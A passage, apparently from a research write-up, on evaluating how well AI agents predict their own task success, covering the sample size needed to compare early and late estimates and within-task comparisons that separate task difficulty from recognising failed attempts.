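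A better comparison of early and late estimates would need more tasks. With standard errors like those above and a correlation of 0.5, about 1,300 to 1,500 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC difference of 0.05. Researchers should compute this difference on the same runs, then bootstrap it by resampling whole tasks and keeping both estimates for each run together.

Researchers should also run each task several times, because a single run per task cannot show whether an agent can recognize a bad attempt or only a hard task. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the others, and its estimates reflect only which half a task is in. Its AUROC is 0.90 across all runs but 0.5 among runs of the same task, where its estimate is always the same. Comparing successes and failures only within each task removes the effect of differences in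 difficulty. Only estimates made after an attempt can do well on this comparison, because an agent cannot recognize a bad attempt before making it.
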